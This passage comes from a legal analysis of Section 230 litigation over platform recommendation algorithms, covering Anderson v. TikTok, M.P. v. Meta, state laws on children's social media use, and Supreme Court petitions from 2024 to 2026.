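EPIC agreed with the Third Circuit's result but not its reasoning. EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* argues that the ordinary three-part test for Section 230 immunity leads to the same result. Under the third part, a court decides whether the alleged harm came from other people's material or from the defendant's own speech or conduct. EPIC agreed that Section 230 would bar a claim based only on Nylah's having seen the video on TikTok. But her mother's complaint was that TikTok kept showing such videos to a child,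 which EPIC considered TikTok's own conduct. This approach avoids inferring what counts as a platform's own speech under Section 230 from what counts as its speech under the First Amendment. However, showing a child videos is harmful only if there is something wrong with the videos, so the alleged harm still depends on other people's material.

### M.P. v. Meta and arranging as publishing

That difficulty determined the outcome of the next major case. In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina, including its pastor, Clementa Pinckney. Pinckney's daughter, who was there during the attack, later sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the initials M.P. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted extreme and racist posts because they hold users' attention, that it showed such posts to Roof, and that they helped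 radicalize him. She described the algorithm as a defective product.

The Fourth Circuit rejected her claims in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc.* (127 F.4th 516) on February 4, 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to review the decision. Under the circuit's precedent, a claim treats a service as a publisher if it seeks to hold the service liable for spreading information to others, based on that information's improper content. Judge Barbara Keenan, writing for the majority, contrasted M.P.'s claims with an earlier case in which a plaintiff sued Amazon over a defective product. Amazon had published the seller's text, but the claim concerned the product itself. M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of post over another.

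Keenan then said that sorting posts to hold attention is obviously something publishers do. Newspaper editors are still acting as publishers when they put the stories they expect to sell the paper at the top of the front page, and she reasoned that using an algorithm to do the same job does not change its nature. She acknowledged widespread concern about how Facebook arranges racist material but said that any change to Section 230 was for Congress to make.

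The comparison works well for ranking in general but less well for personalization, which no newspaper ever practised, as Judge Berzon had pointed out in 2021. Keenan in effect answered that the statute protects the function however a company performs it, as the *Force* majority had also held.

Keenan gave a second reason for dismissing the South Carolina claims, which required proximate cause. Roof's crimes had to be a natural and probable consequence of what Facebook did. The complaint alleged that Roof had viewed extremist content, joined extremist groups and put white supremacist symbols in his profile picture, but it did not state how much time he spent on Facebook or give facts connecting that time to the murders. Keenan could have dismissed these claims on this ground alone, much as the Supreme Court relied on the terrorism law in *Gonzalez* and left Section 230 undecided, but she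 had already decided the Section 230 question.

Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part. She agreed that precedent protected Facebook's choice of posts for Roof's feed, and she rejected the argument that the feed was Facebook's own speech, citing *Anderson* as an example of that argument. But she would have let M.P. pursue a negligence claim based on the words in a feature called "Groups You Should Join", because they came from Facebook rather than a user. The complaint alleged that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. Rushing also thought causation was a much closer question than Keenan did.

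Rushing's distinction is easier to apply than the one the Department of Justice proposed in *Gonzalez*, because Rushing looked for text that the platform had written, whereas the department found an implied message in the "Up next" column. But a company could escape liability by deleting the words and leaving the suggestions on the screen. The majority expressed no opinion on the feature, because M.P. had not alleged that Roof saw those words or joined a particular group after Facebook suggested it.

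### Two rulings on state laws in the summer of 2026

Courts also revisited *Anderson* in challenges to Texas and California laws on children's use of social media. Texas required platforms to keep minors from seeing material that promotes suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse and other harms. On July 24, 2026, the Fifth Circuit kept that requirement blocked in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, holding that Section 230 overrides it. Texas had argued that after *Moody* a platform's curation is its own speech, so Section 230 does not cover it. Judge Dana Douglas called this a "false choice" because the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial decisions from unconstitutional regulation, and Section 230 protects the same decisions from civil liability over other people's content. She wrote that *Anderson* rested on the "flawed premise" that the two protections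 cannot coexist.

She was more cautious about *Anderson*'s result. In a footnote, she left open the possibility that negligence and product claims call for a different analysis from the Texas law, which directly specified what platforms had to filter.

Judge James Ho dissented and adopted *Anderson*'s reasoning in full. He argued that curation is the platform's speech but the posts are not, and that Texas regulated only curation. He compared a feed to a public library, which expresses itself by choosing books but does not speak in the voice of Captain Ahab. The comparison supports the distinction between curation and posts. But a law that requires a library to keep certain books from children also concerns what those books contain. On Ho's own view, such a law restricts the library's speech, which raises a First Amendment problem. He would have postponed that problem by asking the Texas Supreme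 Court to interpret the law first.

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent. Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block that part of the law, arguing that the feeds are protected speech. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on August 5, 2026, in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He divided the companies' systems into two stages. He reasoned that a platform expresses a judgment when it excludes hate speech under its written rules, but expresses nothing when it then predicts which of the remaining videos a user will watch. He observed that no executive at these companies shows people cat videos out of a belief that cats are good, and he described the feed as only "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived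 interests".

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila said that further evidence could change the result. Later that month he also refused to block the law while the companies appealed, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objected that he had arguably read *Moody* narrowly and exploited the questions it left open. The objection has some merit, because Kagan knew that Facebook and YouTube choose posts mostly by users' interests, and she still described their main feeds as expressive without dividing them into stages. But in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier ruling on the same law, the Ninth Circuit had told courts to examine each platform's feed separately. Judges in the District of Columbia and New York had already used Kagan's footnote against platforms, in cases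 against Meta and TikTok, according to the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal.

Davila did not discuss *Anderson*, but his reasoning undercuts its third premise. TikTok told him that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the videos fit the company's values and that the user will enjoy them. Tawainna Anderson had attributed nearly the same message to the For You Page. The Third Circuit ruled against TikTok because it considered the feed expression. Davila also ruled against TikTok, but he found that the company had not shown the feed was expression.

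If Davila is right, the Third Circuit's argument fails for feeds like TikTok's, but TikTok does not automatically regain its immunity. One judge might decide that a feed with no message is a mere conduit for other people's videos, which would favour TikTok, while another might decide that predicting what will hold a child's attention is conduct rather than publishing. In a brief supporting California, EPIC told Davila that these systems evaluate users and do not assess what the videos mean. That fits its view of *Anderson*, where it wanted to hold TikTok responsible for conduct without calling the algorithm speech.

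### The Gonzalez allegations under three approaches

The Gonzalez family's complaint, about ISIS videos that YouTube left up and recommended, shows how far apart these courts are.

| | Leaving the videos up | Recommending them |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit in 2021 | Barred | Barred |
| *Anderson* | Left open, probably barred | Not barred if the feed reflects YouTube's own standards |
| *M.P.* | Barred | Barred |

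In its vacated 2021 opinion, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected YouTube's recommendations because its software treated ISIS videos like any others. The Fourth Circuit would reach the same result without asking about neutrality, because the family's claim depends on YouTube spreading the videos and on their content, which is enough to make it a claim against a publisher. Even Judge Rushing would probably agree, since the family complained about suggested videos rather than words YouTube had written.

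*Anderson* is harder to apply. The family described an algorithm driven by what users had watched, which sounds like the kind that *Moody* did not address, and Google has made no concession like TikTok's. But *Moody* itself described YouTube's homepage as expressive because YouTube applies its Community Guidelines there. If a judge accepted that description, Section 230 would not protect the recommendations. Oddly, YouTube's rules against videos that advocate terrorism would then help expose it to liability for recommending them, while a site with no rules would have a better claim to immunity.

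The Gonzalez family's terrorism claim would have failed after *Taamneh* whichever way the appeals courts read Section 230. Their disagreement matters for claims such as negligence, which do not require proof that a company knowingly helped anyone. A parent who sues over a recommended video in Philadelphia can now get past Section 230 under *Anderson*, while a court in Charleston would follow *M.P.* and reject the same claim on a motion to dismiss.

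## Petitions for a new Supreme Court ruling, 2024 to 2026

Unless Congress amends Section 230, only the Supreme Court can make the rule the same in Philadelphia and Charleston. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case; otherwise, the lower court's ruling stands. Plaintiffs who lost cases against Snap, Meta and X (formerly Twitter) asked the Court for a new ruling on Section 230. Meta later made two requests of its own, after courts in Nevada and Massachusetts let those states' lawsuits against it go ahead.

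| Case | Who asked | Subject | Recommendations at issue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Snap* | A student whose teacher abused him | Snapchat's design | No | Denied July 2, 2024 |
| *M.P. v. Meta* | The daughter of a murdered pastor | Suggested posts and groups | Yes | Denied October 6, 2025 |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* | Two anonymous plaintiffs | Abuse material left online | Not mainly | Denied May 18, 2026 |
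| Nevada case | Meta | Features said to addict children | Only indirectly | Undecided at the end of August 2026 |
| Massachusetts case | Meta | Features said to addict children | Only indirectly | Undecided at the end of August 2026 |

### Doe v. Snap and Justice Thomas's dissent

The plaintiff in *Doe v. Snap* was 15 when his science teacher groomed him for a sexual relationship, first by sending him explicit content on Snapchat, where messages are deleted automatically. He sued Snap for negligent design under Texas law, arguing that the app encouraged minors to lie about their age and helped adults prey on them. The trial court and the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit, and the full Fifth Circuit voted eight to seven against rehearing it.

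When the Supreme Court also declined to hear the case, Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. Thomas wrote in *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* (2024) that the statute says only that a platform is not legally responsible as the publisher or speaker of its users' content. He argued that lower courts had stretched this into protection for platforms' own conduct, even for a website allegedly structured to help human traffickers. He also argued that platforms inconsistently claim their feeds as speech but deny being speakers when someone sues them, a point the Third Circuit later cited in *Anderson*. He expected the Court to have other chances to take up the question but warned that "there is danger in delay".

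Thomas wrote that the Court had been "unable to reach" the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because the claims would have failed anyway. The 2023 opinion said, more accurately, that the Court declined to address it, since the justices could have reviewed the Ninth Circuit's Section 230 ruling first. Goldman replied to Thomas in *Justice Thomas Hates on Section 230. Again* that the justices had had their chance to address it.

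The Snap case might not have settled the *Gonzalez* question anyway. The teacher and the student already knew each other and exchanged private messages, so a ruling on age checks and disappearing messages might not have addressed recommendations. Goldman also thought the suit would fail even if Section 230 did not apply. He argued that Snap is generally not allowed to read private messages, and that the Constitution prevents states from forcing services to check ages or keep messages indefinitely. His point about age checks became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. If the rest of his argument is right, the case had much the same defect as *Gonzalez*.

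Blake Reid, a law professor, focused on the charge of inconsistency in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*. He traced it to the argument over the Texas law on content moderation, when Gorsuch asked Paul Clement, NetChoice's lawyer, whether moderation was the platforms' speech under the First Amendment but not under Section 230. Clement said yes. Reid thought Clement should have distinguished a platform's decisions about what to carry from the posts themselves. Reid also rejected the idea that platforms give up First Amendment rights in exchange for immunity, because the immunity is automatic and Congress can't narrow the Constitution with an ordinary statute.

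Reid's distinction resolves the inconsistency but does not answer the question in *Gonzalez*, because a lawsuit over a recommended video concerns both the platform's decision and the user's post. Reid conceded that the scope of the immunity is arguably ambiguous. Goldman replied that the Court did not need to decide whether Section 230 protects a platform's own conduct, because the statute's text does not protect it. That is correct, but judges disagree about which acts are a platform's own conduct, and Goldman assumes an answer.

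Reid concluded that Thomas and Gorsuch lacked either the votes or a suitable case, "at least for now".

### M.P. v. Meta

The next petition did raise the *Gonzalez* question. M.P., whose father died in the Charleston church shooting, asked the justices whether Section 230 protected Facebook when it recommended posts to Dylann Roof, and whether it did so when Facebook recommended groups. Her lawyers, led by Tillman Breckenridge, began their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) by arguing that the Court had already acknowledged the first question deserved review. They said the Third Circuit, in *Anderson*, had joined the Seventh Circuit in rejecting the broad reading of the statute, and they listed judges elsewhere who wanted to reconsider that reading. They also criticized the comparison with newspapers on much the same ground as Judge Berzon had in 2021.

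Meta's *Brief in Opposition* cited *Gonzalez* as a warning against taking a case that would fail for another reason. Meta called M.P.'s case "a worse case than *Gonzalez*" because the Fourth Circuit had already ruled that her claims also failed for lack of proximate cause, and she did not ask the justices to review that holding. She would therefore have lost even if the justices had agreed with her about Section 230. Meta argued that a ruling for her on Section 230 would be an advisory opinion, which federal courts have no power to give.

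M.P.'s lawyers had anticipated Meta's objection. They wrote that the Fourth Circuit's mistake about Section 230 had affected its view of causation, and that lower courts could escape review by adding weak alternative grounds to their opinions. The second point is fair, since the Supreme Court seldom takes a case to correct a reading of state law, but it does not answer the objection, because the causation holding was enough to end her case even if it was wrong. Meta also pointed out that the Fourth Circuit had expressed no opinion on suggested groups, so the justices would have had no ruling on that question to review.

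The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects bid to sue Meta over church shooting* reported that the Court denied the petition without giving reasons, which ended the lawsuit. The causation holding is a plausible reason for the denial, given why the Court left the Section 230 question open in 2023, but the justices may also have agreed with Meta that the appeals courts did not disagree enough to warrant review.

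### Doe v. X Corp.

*Doe v. X Corp.* was mainly about sexual abuse material that stayed on Twitter. X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026) described the claims as an attempt to make a platform liable for not removing material faster. The case was therefore closer to the other question Thomas raised in 2020, whether people can sue a site that knowingly leaves unlawful material up.

The plaintiffs had unusually broad support. Senator Josh Hawley, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and several child protection groups filed briefs. Seventeen states also asked the justices to take the case, in the Florida Attorney General's *Brief of Florida and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (2026). The justices denied the petition on May 18, 2026, three years to the day after *Gonzalez*. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026),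 records no dissent, even from Thomas.

X had argued that the Ninth Circuit applied a "longstanding consensus interpretation" of the statute. That argument may have mattered because the justices look for questions on which lower courts disagree. *Anderson* created such a disagreement about recommendations, but no other judge joined Judge Matey's opinion on material that a platform knowingly leaves up.

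Eight days later the Court also rejected an appeal by Meta in a suit over harm to young users in Vermont, as Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*. According to SCOTUSblog, Meta had asked the Court to decide only what a plaintiff must show before a state's courts have jurisdiction over an out-of-state company. The denial therefore has no bearing on Section 230.

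### Meta asks for a ruling

Meta's next two petitions did concern Section 230. Nevada had sued the company in January 2024, filing separate complaints about Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. The state alleged that Meta had designed the three platforms to addict children through endless feeds, autoplaying videos, posts that vanish after 24 hours, notifications and visible likes.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District Court*, decided on April 24, 2026, the Nevada Supreme Court let the case proceed. The judges followed their 2025 ruling against TikTok, which held that Section 230 bars claims over the content of posts but not claims over design features that work the same way regardless of content. They also held that the First Amendment did not protect the features.

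Nevada has brought similar suits against TikTok, Snap, YouTube and Kik. In *Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory*, the Nevada Attorney General welcomed a companion ruling against Snap, saying it cleared the way for a trial over harm to children. Goldman, in *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings*, thought the Snap opinion read like a law student's exam answer worth a B- or C+.

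In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (No. 26-185), filed in August 2026, Meta asks whether Section 230 bars claims over "editorial decisions about how to publish third-party content", and whether the First Amendment protects the same decisions. Meta argues that publishers have always done more than accept or reject each item. A newspaper decides which stories go on the front page, how large the headlines are and how often to print. On this view, an endless feed and a 24-hour limit on how long content stays up are decisions about how much to publish and for how long.

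Meta supports this reading by arguing that "publisher" must cover more than liability for what a post says, because the word "speaker" already covers that. It also points out that when Congress exempted some sex-trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018, it left subsection (c)(1) unchanged. Meta infers that Congress approved the broad interpretation then prevailing in the courts. This inference is weak for recommendations, because *Force* and *Dyroff* were not decided until 2019.

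Meta also argues that the Nevada judges contradicted themselves. The judges reasoned that Section 230 does not protect the features because designing them was Meta's own choice, and that the First Amendment does not protect them because that choice was not expressive enough. "Each conclusion is wrong, but both cannot be right," Meta's lawyers wrote. But both could be right if a feature is the company's own conduct and expresses nothing. Judge Davila took a similar view of personalized feeds, at least for the First Amendment.

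### Meta's account of the disagreement

Meta counts eight courts on its side and four against it. The eight are the First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits, the highest courts of Texas and Wisconsin, and a mid-level New York appeals court. The four are the Third and Fourth Circuits and the highest courts of Massachusetts and Nevada.

The Fourth Circuit's place on the second list is surprising because Meta won *M.P.* there in 2025. The petition does not mention *M.P.* and relies on *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, a 2022 decision of the same court. *Henderson* established the improper-content test that the court applied in *M.P.* M.P.'s claim met that test because she complained about racist posts. Nevada says its claim does not, because an endless feed can keep a child online whatever the posts are about. Meta disputes this, citing passages in which the state complains that children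 saw harmful material.

So the eight-to-four count mostly concerns whether Section 230 covers claims that do not depend on harmful content. The question in *Gonzalez* was about recommending videos whose content was the whole problem. On that question, the Fourth Circuit agrees with the platforms, and only the Third Circuit, of the four courts on Meta's second list, has clearly ruled against them.

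Meta's description of the law had also changed. When it opposed M.P.'s petition in 2025, Meta told the justices that the appeals courts were "largely in accord", that *Anderson* had not departed from the usual rule, and that any disagreement was narrow and needed more rulings from lower courts. In 2026 it wrote, "No further percolation is needed." The rulings against it in Nevada and Massachusetts explain part of the change, but courts had already decided *Henderson* and *Anderson* when Meta opposed the 2025 petition.

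Meta repeatedly cited *Gonzalez* when it opposed Supreme Court review, but its Nevada petition does not cite the case. A ruling for Meta would still probably answer the question left open in 2023, because if the statute protects decisions about how and to whom a service shows other people's posts, it protects recommendations. A ruling for Nevada might not answer it, because the justices could hold that endless scrolling is unprotected without deciding whether the statute protects the choice of videos.

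The early stage of the case could be an obstacle, because the Supreme Court normally reviews only final state court decisions and Nevada has not yet had to prove anything. Meta relies on *Atlantic Richfield v. Christian*, a 2020 decision that treated a similar stand-alone proceeding in a state's highest court as final. Meta also presents the early stage as an advantage, since no factual disputes would complicate the legal questions. *Gonzalez* had no factual disputes either, but the justices still found the complaint too weak to support a ruling.

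Meta also petitioned in the Massachusetts case (No. 26-216) and served the papers on August 7, according to its *Certificate of Service* (2026). The state's highest court had ruled on April 10 that Section 230 did not bar the attorney general's suit over Instagram's design, as the law firm Crowell & Moring described in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). The court adopted the *Henderson* test, which allowed the suit to proceed on the basis that the posts themselves were not the source of the alleged harm. Meta counters that the state is trying to hold it accountable for other people's content, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026).

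### Appeals and verdicts in the meantime

Platforms sued in federal court in the western states now have to wait longer for an appeal. Meta and TikTok had asked the Ninth Circuit to review rulings by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling the federal addiction lawsuits in California. She had held that Section 230 narrowed the claims but did not bar them all. Appeals courts usually hear appeals only after a case is over, but they make an exception for some immunities from suit, such as the one that protects government officials, because a defendant who has to stand trial has already lost that protection.

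On August 10, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not entitle Meta and TikTok to an immediate appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that it "merely provides a defense to liability" (MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). The panel therefore lacked jurisdiction and dismissed the appeals. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal* reported that the panel had affirmed Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but the panel did not review whether her ruling was correct. According to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026), about 2,400 suits could proceed with that question undecided.

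After the ruling, a platform must usually go through a trial before it can appeal a judge's rejection of its Section 230 defence, whereas a plaintiff can appeal at once if the judge accepts the defence and dismisses the whole case. A platform can still get a case dismissed at the start, but the ruling weakens the common argument that Congress meant to protect websites from lawsuits as well as damages. It also strengthens Meta's claim that the federal cases will take years to reach the Supreme Court.

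In March 2026 a state court jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health through addictive features. Meta has asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The Nevada case involves the same dispute, but a judge who rules on Section 230 in the Los Angeles case will have a full trial record.

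The New York lawsuit *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* is much closer to *Gonzalez*. The plaintiffs alleged that violent content on social media had inspired the white supremacist who murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022, and that addictive features had kept him watching. In 2025 a mid-level appeals court ruled for the companies under Section 230 and the First Amendment, in the New York decision on Meta's list of eight. It reasoned that the alleged addiction could not be separated from the content.

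The litigation was continuing in August 2026, when TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, filed a brief citing the briefs that Google and the federal government had filed in *Gonzalez*. A ruling on proximate cause alone would leave Section 230 undecided, as the *Gonzalez* opinion did. The justices relied on a federal law in 2023, but proximate cause here would be a requirement of state law. If New York's courts rejected the claims on that ground alone, the US Supreme Court could not use the case to rule on Section 230, because it cannot review a state court's judgment that rests on an independent ground of state law.
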